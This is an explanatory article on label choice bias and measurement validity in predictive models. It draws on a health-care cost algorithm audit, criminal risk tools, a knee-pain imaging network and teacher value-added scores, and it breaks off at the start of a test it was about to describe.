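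Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) write in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, that a model trained on a biased proxy will be biased whatever features it uses. The example shows that this isn't strictly true, but it is a safe assumption when the features come from insurance claims, which contain a lot of information about past spending.

### When a proxy does harm

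Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) work out the general condition in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*. Write G = Y − Y* for the gap between the proxy and the target outcome. If a model fits a straight line to the proxy using one feature X, the slope it learns is

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = Cov(X, Y*) / Var(X) + Cov(X, G) / Var(X)

Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and Var is variance, a measure of spread. The first term on the right is the slope the model would have learned from the target itself. The second is the error from using the proxy. It is zero if the gap is uncorrelated with the feature, so random mistakes in the proxy add only noise. If the gap is correlated with the feature, the slope is wrong however large the sample is. Mikhaeil and colleagues prove a version of this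 for any number of features.

A gap between cost and need can be correlated with patients' diagnoses without harming a group. If every medical bill rose by 10%, the gap would be larger for sicker patients, but ranking patients by cost would still put them in the same order. Label choice bias harms a group when the gap differs between groups among people with the same need, and the features let the model learn that difference.

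Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, writes the group difference as

E[Y − Y* | Black] < 0 and E[Y − Y* | White] > 0

and notes that a proxy can be like this and still be correct on average. For example, if a hospital converts cost into need at the overall rate of $900 per unit, a patient with a need of 10 appears to need 11.1 in group A and 8.9 in group B. With equal numbers of such patients in the two groups, the errors cancel out, and the overall average is exactly right.

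### The wrong label and the badly recorded one

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this mechanism is distinct from other sources of algorithmic bias and harder to detect. In the audit, A is cost and B is need. A pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, is meant to measure the right thing but works less well on Black patients. Doctors can discover this by comparing its readings with blood tests. According to the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, to discover a wrong target, someone has to state what the model should be predicting and then test it against that.

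The guide gives several examples from health care, including these:

| Purpose | Hoped for | Predicted or recorded | Why they differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing patients for extra care | Health need | Total cost of care | Hospitals and insurers spend less on equally sick Black patients |
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient is expected to use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
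| Scheduling clinic visits | Patients who choose not to come | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more barriers to getting there |
| Preventive care | New cases of a disease | An insurance code for the disease | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital's billing and the patient's insurance |

The cost and appointment records may be completely accurate, so the mistake was to use spending and missed visits as labels. The insurance code, by contrast, is supposed to record the disease but fails to do so for some patients, which is the same problem as the missing diagnoses in the earlier illness example.

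Recording errors and poor proxies need different remedies. A hospital can improve a badly recorded label by testing more people or coding more carefully, but even perfectly recorded costs would not measure health need. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a 2026 review, uses one term, "labeling bias," for both human error and inadequate proxies.

### What happened with other labels

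Obermeyer and colleagues had already made the comparison of labels that Watson-Daniels and colleagues later made with a synthetic version of the hospital's records. With the real records, the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest looked like this:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients' share of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
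| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. Compared with the group selected by cost, this group accounted for about a quarter less of the hospital's costs but two-fifths more of its patients' chronic illness.

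A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health need, and its validity has to be tested too. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* acknowledges that patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients more often go undiagnosed, the audit understated how much sicker they were.

Doctors did little to correct the tool's choices. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who actually enrolled. Picking patients at random from each score band, at the rate doctors enrolled them, would have produced 18.3%. The study describes this as doctors redressing a small part of the bias, though by its own statistical test the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band would have produced 26.9%. (Later work asks how enrolment itself affects the measured error rates.)

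The researchers had no contact with the tool's developer until they finished their analysis. The developer then repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they tried a label combining predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The study says they planned to build an improved version into a future release.

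The study didn't name the tool, but New York's financial and health regulators identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro and called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not" (FOX 5 New York, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). Their letter of 25 October 2019 told the company to prove that the tool wasn't racially biased or stop using it (Becker's Hospital Review, *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*). UnitedHealth defended the product (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019). In December, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked two federal agencies and five large insurers what they were doing about bias in health algorithms.

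### When cost is the right target

Cost is a good prediction target when the decision depends on cost. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) says that spending forecasts can inform insurance prices, the reserves insurers hold for future claims, and risk adjustment, which moves money towards insurers whose members are likely to cost more. It adds that predicted spending alone may be inappropriate for finding people who would benefit from extra care.

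Even the financial uses can affect patients. If risk adjustment pays insurers according to past spending, they receive $800 per unit of need for group B and $1,000 for group A. These payments help maintain the old difference in care, even though the forecast is correct.

A health system could also say that it runs its care programme to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this makes cost a reasonable choice, and note that nonprofit hospitals, academics and government agencies made it too. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that cost summarises health needs efficiently and is available in many datasets without cleaning. But the evidence he and his colleagues review shows that these programmes don't reduce total costs. They prevent crises that put people in hospital, but spending on primary care and help at home goes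 up. So a manager who cared only about money would have done better to predict avoidable cost, which would also have selected more Black patients.

Strictly, a manager who wants to cut spending should predict how much a care programme would save on each patient, and a doctor should predict how much it would improve each patient's health. A patient's high need doesn't guarantee savings or better health. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, a 2026 study of people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for those on low incomes, compared selecting patients by predicted risk and by predicted benefit. Selecting by benefit led to meaningfully fewer emergency and hospital visits, although similar shares of patients took part. It tended to select people with a new diagnosis, a refused insurance claim or a new social need, while selecting by risk favoured people with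 several long-standing illnesses. This was a cohort study, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. Still, it casts doubt on the original tools' assumption that patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and on whether chronic conditions are the obvious thing to predict instead of cost.

### Recent attempts to compare labels

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes a metric for spotting a bad label before training a full model. The metric, AEquity, compares how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients chosen by total cost, it differed between Black and White patients by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). Among those chosen by active chronic conditions, there was no clear difference (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). This agrees with the audit. But among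 lower-risk patients, the metric differed by race for every label. The method also requires someone to suggest the labels to compare.

A model can also look better or worse depending on which measure of need is used to evaluate it. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before hospitals use it, reports that a model's scores had a correlation of 0.370 with one measure of need and 0.724 with another, patients' ratings of their own health. The higher figure is partly circular, because the model also used those ratings as inputs. A hospital could make the same mistake if it checked a new label against one of its model's inputs.

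### Re-arrest as a proxy for offending

The hospital could try other labels because its records already contained diagnoses and blood tests. Developers don't have that option when they build software for American courts to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody has a record of every crime each person commits, so developers use later arrests or convictions.

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) explains that people equally likely to reoffend may not be equally likely to be arrested. Racial minorities tend to face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, which police actively look for. Recent tests of the tools have therefore concentrated on violent crime, but the paper argues that arrests for violence also need checking before anyone treats them as a reliable proxy.

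Testing a tool on arrests can hide the problem, as with cost. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) first compared people in Harris County, Texas, who had similar arrest histories, and found only modest racial bias in risk tools. But similar arrest histories can conceal different amounts of crime. The study therefore estimated offending as

offences = arrests / arrest rate

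using national surveys to work out the arrest rate for each kind of crime and each group. For example, ten arrests suggest 50 offences if police make an arrest for one offence in five, but 100 if they do so for one in ten. This can correct a comparison between groups, but it doesn't reveal which individuals offended, so it can't supply the true label for each person in a training set.

Adding information can make the predictions worse. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel simulate offending and arrests and compare a simple model with one that also uses information about neighbourhood policing. The larger model always predicts arrests better, but in some conditions it predicts offending worse.

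Suppose two people each have one past arrest. Police make an arrest for one offence in ten in the first person's neighbourhood and one in five in the second's. This suggests that the first person has probably committed about ten offences and the second about five. Suppose both then move halfway towards a typical level of six offences, so the first commits 8 more and the second 5.5. The expected numbers of new arrests are 0.8 and 1.1. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will rate the second person as the higher risk, though the first will commit more crime. A model that uses only past arrests will rate them equally, which is less wrong.

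*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that the problem with COMPAS, one of the best-known of these tools, is the human decision to use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't give the court a replacement for that proxy. The court can still stop using the score, describe it as a forecast of arrest rather than reoffending, or model how offences turn into arrests.

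Mikhaeil and colleagues take the last approach, treating the true outcome as unknown and adding assumptions about how the proxy depends on it. In their simulated crime example, this predicts offending better than dropping the misleading feature. But researchers can't settle all the assumptions from the data alone, so the method needs good outside knowledge. Without it, the method can only show how much the predictions change when the assumptions do. For diabetes, they could use public-health research on how common the disease is to account for undiagnosed cases. Researchers doing the same for crime have to rely on what people report in surveys about crimes they have suffered or drugs they have used.

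## Measuring severe knee pain: the radiologist's grade or the patient's report

Doctors can judge how much a knee hurts by asking the patient or by looking at an X-ray, and the two often disagree. Black Americans with osteoarthritis, a disease that wears away the cartilage in a joint, report more knee pain than White Americans whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Researchers had mostly attributed this difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress. In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues, including Mullainathan and Obermeyer, published a study in Nature Medicine that tested another possible explanation, that the standard way of grading X-rays misses some of the damage that causes pain.

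### Two measures of a bad knee

A radiologist gives each knee a Kellgren-Lawrence grade from 0 (no sign of osteoarthritis) to 4 (severe), based on signs such as bony spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. A grade of 2 or more counts as osteoarthritis. The scale dates from 1957, and Kellgren and Lawrence developed it in White British populations. *Automatic Grading of Individual Knee Osteoarthritis Features in Plain Radiographs* calls it the gold standard for X-rays, but notes that it depends on the reader's judgement and combines several features into one number.

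Patients report their pain on the Knee injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score (KOOS). Its pain scale has nine questions about how often the knee hurts and how badly it hurts during activities such as straightening it fully. Each question has five possible answers, worth 0 to 4 points, and the total becomes a score from 100 (no pain) down to 0 (extreme pain):

score = 100 − 100 × (points / 36)

The radiologist's grade measures visible damage of familiar kinds, while the patient's score measures how much the knee hurts in use. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, found that 19% of knees with a grade of 0 were painful enough to count as symptomatic, while 27% of knees with a grade of 4 were not.

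A surgeon also needs to know whether a new knee would help. Replacement removes damaged tissue, so it should relieve pain that comes from that tissue, but not pain that comes from stress or isolation. Surgeons therefore want evidence from the X-ray as well as the patient's report.

Pierson and colleagues counted a KOOS score of 86.1 or below as severe pain. *The effect of patient characteristics on variability in pain and function* derives this cutoff from a rule that the patient must answer at least half the questions at least one step below the best answer. With nine questions, that means five, which gives a score of 100 − 100 × 5/36 = 86.1. So a patient who gives the second-best answer to five questions and the best answer to the other four counts as having severe pain. The rule was meant to find people with enough symptoms that they might see a doctor, and it also required poor scores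 on other parts of the questionnaire. *Knee Injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score (KOOS) Responder Criteria* lists 86.1 as the threshold for a "symptomatic knee" and about 89 as the score at which patients find their symptoms acceptable.

Hill and colleagues classify pain as severe only when the score is below 50. In the cohort that both teams used, about 38% of knees scored 86.1 or less, but only about 4% scored below 50. The choice of cutoff doesn't affect the study's main result, which uses the whole scale, but it does affect the estimate of who would qualify for surgery.

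### Training a network on reported pain

The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. Pierson and colleagues used 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each covering one knee at one visit. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than those of other patients, 97% of whom were White. Black patients' knees also had worse grades, with 56% at grade 2 or above, compared with 46% of all knees.

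The team trained a convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, on 2,877 of the patients and kept the other 1,295 for the final test. The network's only input was the X-ray. Training minimised

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ · Σⱼ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²

Here Y is the reported pain score and Ŷ is the network's prediction. The Cⱼ are 19 features that radiologists scored, including the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, and λ sets their weight. The second term steers the network towards medically meaningful patterns, but pain is still the main target.

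### What it means to explain 43% of a gap

To find out how much of the racial gap a measure explains, the team fitted this equation to the 1,295 test patients:

pain score = a + b · Black + c · severity

The variable Black is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, so b is the gap between Black patients and other patients with the same severity. Without the severity term, the gap is 10.6 points. It falls to 9.7 points with the radiologist's grade as the measure of severity, and to 6.1 points with the network's prediction. The share of the gap that a measure explains is the fall divided by the original gap, which for the network is (10.6 − 6.1) / 10.6, or about 43%.

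| Pain gap, in points | Unadjusted | Same grade | Same network score | Explained by grade | Explained by network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income below $50,000 and others | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| No college degree and others | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The 95% confidence intervals for race are 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

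The gap shrinks by c times the difference between the two groups' average severity. A measure therefore explains a gap only if its average differs between the groups and it tracks pain among people in the same group.

The network explained only 16% of the variance in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. This is consistent with the 43% figure because most of the variation in pain is between people of the same race. Since 16% of patients are Black, a racial gap of 10.6 points contributes a variance of about 0.16 × 0.84 × 10.6² ≈ 15, which is only about 6% of the total of 16.2² ≈ 262.

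The low figure matters much more for an individual patient. It implies a typical error of about 15 points (the square root of 0.84 × 262), which is larger than the racial gap. A low severity score from the network would be a poor reason to doubt someone who says their knee hurts.

### The label and the sample

Pierson and colleagues thought the network did well because its training patients were diverse, so they retrained it without any Black patients. For comparison, they also trained it on five sets of the same size that included Black patients but left out other patients at random. On average, the networks trained on diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. The network trained without Black patients explained 2.3 times as much as the grade did, or about a fifth of the gap.

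Both the label and the training sample mattered. Predicting reported pain more than doubled the share explained, even with no Black patients in the training data, and including Black patients doubled it again.

A diverse sample would probably not have helped if the label had still been the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. To check their method, the team also trained a network of the same design to predict that grade, and its predictions explained 87% of the variance in the radiologists' grades. A network that copies the grade so closely should explain about as little of the racial gap as the grade does. A standard accuracy test would not reveal this, because it uses the same grades. Researchers already use software of this kind. *Influence of major trauma and lower limb loss on radiographic progression*, for example, relied on a program that assigns Kellgren-Lawrence grades with 82% accuracy.

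The patients' own reports, which were also in the dataset, revealed the problem with the radiologist's grade. Similarly, hospital records of illness revealed the label choice bias in predictions of cost. A second label can expose a bias that the expert's label hides, but a disagreement between the two doesn't show which one is biased.

### Are the missing causes in the knee?

Pierson and colleagues concluded that much of the extra pain comes from things inside the knee that the grade doesn't capture. One of them, Jure Leskovec, went further in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), saying that "the pain is, in fact, in the knee, not somewhere else". He argued that if the pain were not in the knee, even AI would fail to capture it. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, object that Pierson and colleagues assume a cause inside the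 knee without giving a causal explanation.

Leskovec's statement is too strong, because 6.1 of the 10.6 points remain unexplained. They could come from stress, damage that X-rays don't show, or differences in how people answer the questionnaire. Tradeoffs' *This algorithm can help docs better ID pain in Black patients* (2021) concludes more carefully that outside factors may still matter but may have received too much attention.

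Even the 43% may not all come from the knee. Image models can learn shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the data without being what the builders care about, such as a mark that one hospital puts on its films. The researchers ran several checks for this:

- They covered parts of the X-ray to see which ones changed the prediction. In the example they published, the important parts were in and around the joint.
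- They controlled for age, sex, body mass index, past injuries, the clinic and other factors. The network's score still predicted pain.
- They trained on four of the five clinics and tested on the fifth, for each clinic in turn. On average, the network explained 31% of the racial gap at the new clinic, compared with 7% for the grade.
- They controlled for race, income and education. The score still predicted pain, and it did so better than the grade within every group.

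These checks make a crude shortcut unlikely, though some are weaker than they look. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical image models, warns, based on eye photographs, that a model can rely on the right region but use the wrong feature within it. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that some shortcuts also work on data from other places, so testing a model on such data can miss them.

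Race itself is the most worrying possible shortcut. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that networks can tell Black patients from White ones in X-rays of the chest, neck and hand, which human experts generally can't do. The researchers couldn't identify which image features the networks used. They didn't test knees, but knees are unlikely to be an exception.

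The check that controls for race rules out a network that recognises only race, but not one that recognises both race and damage. Suppose that knee damage is equally common in Black and White patients, and that something outside the knee lowers every Black patient's score by 10 points. A network that can recognise race will reduce its error by predicting the effect of the damage and then subtracting 10 points for Black patients. If it predicts 75 for a White patient and a Black patient, it has subtracted 25 points for the White patient's damage, but only 15 for the Black patient's damage and 10 for race. Black and White patients with the same prediction report the same pain on average, so the adjusted gap is zero. The network therefore appears to explain the whole gap, even though none of it comes from the knee. It also passes the check, because damage still predicts pain within each group.

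The retraining experiment provides the best evidence against this possibility. A network trained without any Black patients could not have learned to subtract points for being Black, yet it still explained about a fifth of the gap, so that part of the result is hard to attribute to race recognition. The rest of the 43% is more doubtful, because adding Black patients could have taught the network to detect kinds of damage that are more common among them, or to recognise their race. Removing lower-income or less-educated patients also made the results worse, and income is presumably harder to recognise from a knee image than race. This favours the damage explanation, though only somewhat, since Black patients in the study were more likely to have low incomes.

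The scans give mixed evidence on whether the network detects real damage. For 22% of the observations, radiologists had also scored an MRI scan, which shows cartilage and other soft tissue that X-rays don't. Their MRI scores explained only 2% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's scores explained 52% in the same subset. Radiologists may overlook the same damage on both kinds of image, or some of what the network detects may not be damage. But a worse score from the network predicted a slightly larger rise in the Kellgren-Lawrence grade at later visits, even among patients who started with the same grade, as one would expect if the network were detecting early disease.

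Nobody knows which features the network uses. In The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis*, the osteoarthritis researcher Amanda Nelson suggests that it may be detecting bone that is starting to harden just below the cartilage. Radiologists already record hardened bone, but controlling for all 19 features they record barely changed how well the network's score predicted pain. If Nelson is right, the hardening must be too slight or too early for radiologists to record.

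### Errors in patients' reports

The study treats the patient's report as the truth about pain. Kelli Allen, who studies racial differences in osteoarthritis pain, told The Science Writer that self-reports will always be the best way to measure pain. Doctors' impressions, the obvious substitute, have a poor record. Grote and Keeling cite research in which clinicians wrongly believed that Black people have thicker skin and less sensitive nerve endings.

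Patients' reports contain errors. Hill and colleagues say that for people of this age, a KOOS score has to change by at least 20 points before one can be confident that the change is real. Random errors of this kind matter little when comparing group averages, but a systematic difference in how groups describe pain would distort the comparison. If one group tended to describe the same pain as "moderate" and another as "mild", the 10.6-point gap would partly reflect word choice, and a network that could recognise the groups would learn that difference too. The study can't detect this because all its measures of pain depend on what patients say.

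### Who would qualify for surgery

Black patients in the study had 22% lower odds of knee surgery than other patients, and more than twice the odds of treatment with opioids. To estimate how much the choice of measure could matter, Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that makes a knee eligible for replacement if it has a grade of 3 or 4 and the patient has severe pain. They then replaced the grade with the network's score, divided into five levels so that the same number of knees counted as severely damaged under both measures.

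The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. The share with severe pain that didn't qualify fell from 51% to 40%. Eligibility also rose from 10% to 13% for lower-income patients and from 9% to 14% for patients without a degree.

The researchers call this analysis speculative. Official guidelines require only some visible damage, although patients with higher grades are more likely to get surgery, and the team had no record of how surgeons decided. The rule also counts anyone scoring 86.1 or below as being in severe pain, including people with mild symptoms who would be unlikely to want an operation. Most importantly, no trial has shown whether the benefit of a knee replacement depends on how the X-ray looks. The simulation shows that the choice of measure could double Black patients' access to surgery, but not that the extra operations would help them.

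Pierson and colleagues suggest giving doctors the network's score as an aid, alongside a map of the areas of the X-ray that influenced it. Grote and Keeling argue that doctors may use such a tool even if it is more accurate for Black patients than for White ones, as long as the final diagnoses are fair, since these are what affect patients.

### Later studies

Other teams have confirmed that knee images contain information about pain, but mostly with the same patients. Hill and colleagues trained a similar network on the Osteoarthritis Initiative's X-rays. They cropped each image to a single knee, partly to remove marks left by particular clinics, and the network still explained 14% of the variance in pain. It caught 56% of the painful knees that radiologists had graded 0. This result is less impressive because a closely related version, which looked for scores below 90, wrongly flagged 39%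 of the knees without that much pain. They didn't analyse the results by race. In *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI*, Schiratti, Dubois and colleagues (2021) predicted pain from MRI scans in the same cohort with moderate success.

Nobody appears to have published a test of Pierson's network on patients from outside the Osteoarthritis Initiative, or to have used it in a clinic. Data suitable for such a test are now available in the *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* (2024), which contains 503,261 X-rays from 83,011 patients, 40% of them African American, along with pain scores and records of surgery.

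In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) used these records to sort about 20,000 patients with knee osteoarthritis into three groups. One group had typical pain of 8 out of 10, twice that of the other two, but only moderate damage by Kellgren-Lawrence grade. Black patients made up 54% of this group, compared with 29% and 31% of the others. Patients in this group were also slower to get a knee replacement than those in the group with the most visible damage, even after the researchers adjusted for grade, pain, age, sex and race.

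The pattern that prompted Pierson's study also appears in these separate hospital data. But the researchers call the group "pain-dominant" because its pain is out of proportion to its grades, which came from software trained to assign them. Some of these patients may have damage that the grade misses. One way to find out would be to run a network trained on reported pain on the same X-rays.

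## Testing whether a measure captures its construct

X-ray grades and patients' reports of pain can disagree, and there is no perfect measure to check them against. Psychologists and education researchers have long faced the same problem with intelligence and reading ability, and have developed checks that a measure should pass even when the construct cannot be observed directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) apply these checks to machine learning and argue that many of the harms blamed on biased systems come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization.

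One of their cases is a score for how effective a teacher is. It makes a good worked example because researchers have tried almost every check on such scores.

### How schools score teachers

A value-added score measures how much better or worse a teacher's pupils do in tests than their earlier results predict. If a class should average 60 in maths and averages 63, the teacher gets credit for 3 points. A widely used commercial version, the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), assumes that

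pupil's score = district average + Σ (share of teaching time × teacher's effect) + error

where the sum covers the pupil's current and past teachers in that subject.

The number of US states that required measures of pupils' achievement in teacher evaluations rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 in 2015, according to the Education Commission of the States' *Use of Student Test Scores in Teacher Evaluations*. Many have since dropped the requirement, but the scores still matter in some places. In Tennessee, pupils' growth makes up 35% of the rating of a teacher whose subject has a state test, according to the state Department of Education's *Teacher Evaluation Report* (2026). To get tenure there, a new teacher needs an overall rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in the last two years of a five-year probation.

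### Reliability

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach focus on test-retest reliability, which compares results from different times. They cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Another kind of reliability is agreement between people who judge the same thing, which matters when people or AI models supply the labels.

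Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, give a formula that shows where such swings come from. The reliability of one year's score is

lasting variance / (lasting variance + one-year variance + pupil variance / number of pupils)

The lasting variance comes from stable differences between teachers, and the one-year variance from anything that affects a whole class for a year, such as a disruptive pupil. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.15 for lasting differences, 0.15 for one-year differences and 0.5 for pupils, in classes of 25. The reliability is then 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0225 + 0.01), or about 0.41. Averaging three years of scores raises it to about 0.68.

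These figures are invented, but the result is realistic. Amrein-Beardsley, Lavery and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Validity Evidence Surrounding the Use of Value-Added Models*, reviewed 75 articles and found wide agreement that the correlation between a teacher's scores in successive years lies between 0.18 and 0.64. At the midpoint, 0.41, fewer than 1 in 200 teachers who score as low as Clifford would score as high as he did the next year. A large city will still have a few such teachers, so his case illustrates the problem without showing its typical size.

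### Seven kinds of validity

A reliable measure can still be wrong. A bathroom scale that always adds five kilos is perfectly consistent. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts, which come to these questions for a teacher's score:

| Kind of validity | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content | Do they cover what effective teaching consists of, and only that? |
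| Convergent | Do they agree with other sound measures of teaching? |
| Discriminant | Do they pick up things other than teaching? |
| Predictive | Do they predict related outcomes that did not go into them? |
| Hypothesis | Do they support what researchers already believe about good teaching? |
| Consequential | What happens when schools use them? |

Face validity catches only the crudest failures, such as Clifford's two scores. Jacobs and Wallach regard it as necessary but far from enough.

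Content validity can be checked without data, by asking which meaning of the construct is intended ("good student" has more than one), whether the measure includes the right components, and whether it combines them correctly. Test scores, for example, leave out much of what teachers do. In Tennessee, teachers without a growth score of their own use one for the whole school or district, so part of a music teacher's rating can depend on results in maths and English. The EVAAS formula also assumes that teachers' effects add up, and has no term for classmates or textbooks. Switching tests in one district would have changed the average teacher's performance pay by $2,178, according to research by Papay that Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues cite.

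Convergent validity is harder to judge. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Across Tennessee, the correlation between classroom observations and growth scores is between 0.28 and 0.31, depending on the observation method. The Tennessee Department of Education calls this "somewhat strong" and treats it as evidence that the observations are valid. Random error lowers any correlation, so this one is less weak than it sounds. If the growth scores had a reliability of 0.41 and the observations 0.6, their expected correlation would be only √(0.41 × 0.6), or about 0.5, even if both measured exactly the same thing. Agreement can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two tools for predicting reoffending will tend to agree if both use arrests, however flawed the arrest data are.

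Bitler and colleagues checked discriminant validity with an outcome that teachers can't affect. Using data on more than 360,000 New York pupils, they calculated teachers' "effects" on height. In fourth grade, the standard deviation of these effects was 0.22, or about 0.65 inches, compared with 0.29 for maths and 0.26 for English.

The apparent effects of teachers on height were mostly noise, and the evidence is against the other explanation, that schools were putting children who were about to grow into certain classes. A teacher's effect on height in one year did not predict the effect in the next, and was unrelated to the same teacher's effect on test results. When Bitler and colleagues used several years of data to separate lasting effects from one-year ones, the effect on height fell to zero. The check of discriminant validity had therefore revealed a reliability problem. Using several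 years of data addresses it, but Bitler and colleagues note that models that do this are rare outside research.

Fifth-grade teachers can't affect their pupils' fourth-grade results, yet Rothstein found in 2010 that these teachers' value-added scores predicted them, which suggests that the scores partly reflect which pupils a teacher gets. Kane and Staiger, however, randomly assigned teachers to classes within Los Angeles schools and found that ordinary value-added scores were roughly unbiased predictors of the classes' results. Random assignment within schools can't reveal bias between schools. Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger, in *Methodological Concerns About the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS)*, studied more than 1,700 Houston teachers and found that scores varied with the make-up of the school, possibly more than in other value-added models.

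The best evidence for the scores is their predictive validity, since they predict later outcomes that were not used to calculate them. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff linked school records to tax records and found that pupils of teachers with high scores were more likely to attend college, earned more as adults and were less likely to become teenage parents.

Hypothesis validity overlaps with this, as Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge. One reasonable hypothesis is that teachers whose lessons match the test's content will get higher scores. Polikoff and Porter found almost no relationship between the two, and asked what the scores were measuring if they had so little to do with the content or quality of teaching.

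Consequential validity concerns how using the scores affects people. According to Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues, common worries are that teachers will avoid the neediest pupils, teach to the test, or cheat. The evidence on benefits is mixed. Critics of EVAAS writing in the education magazine Kappan found no sign that it had brought Houston the gains its superintendent expected. In Tennessee, researchers at Vanderbilt University found that achievement improved more than expected after the state reformed teacher evaluation in 2011. But the reform also brought more classroom observation and feedback, so the scores may not have caused the improvement.

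### Is fairness part of validity?

Some psychologists would separate the validity of a measure from the consequences of using it. In *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, Tay, Woo and colleagues say that a model has measurement bias if it treats people from different groups differently when they have the same true level of the construct. If two groups differ on the construct, an unbiased measure will give them different average scores. Using those scores to hire people may still be unfair, but that is a question about the decision to select on that construct. Jacobs and Wallach instead follow the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that the consequences of using a measure bear on its validity. Separating the two makes it easier to say that a score is accurate but that nobody should be fired because of it. However, the people who validate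 a measure may then leave the question of how it should be used to somebody else.

Jacobs and Wallach also apply their framework to fairness, which they call an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in several, sometimes conflicting, ways. Their main example is the court tool COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of re-arrest for both groups. These definitions of fairness correspond to the two ways of counting false alarms in Wisconsin. No realistic tool can satisfy both when the groups' re-arrest rates differ.

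Jacobs and Wallach argue that this dispute is about values, and that presenting it as mathematics shuts out the people whom the tool affects. That seems right about the choice between the definitions. But the mathematics was also useful, because without it people could have kept hoping for a tool that satisfied everyone.

### A statistical test of discriminant validity

A measure can properly correlate with race or income if the construct does too, so anyone checking it needs some idea of how much correlation to expect. Only 18% of the patients the health-cost tool chose were Black, which Jacobs and Wallach treat as a threat to discriminant validity. But Black patients made up an even smaller share of the sample, so the 18% figure alone isn't evidence of a problem.

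Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a formal test that compares predictions instead. A permissible proxy is a reasonable stand-in for the target outcome, such as a law student's grades. An impermissible proxy is something the model should not be predicting, such as gender. The test asks whether a finished model's score predicts every permissible proxy better than the impermissible one. It works as follows:

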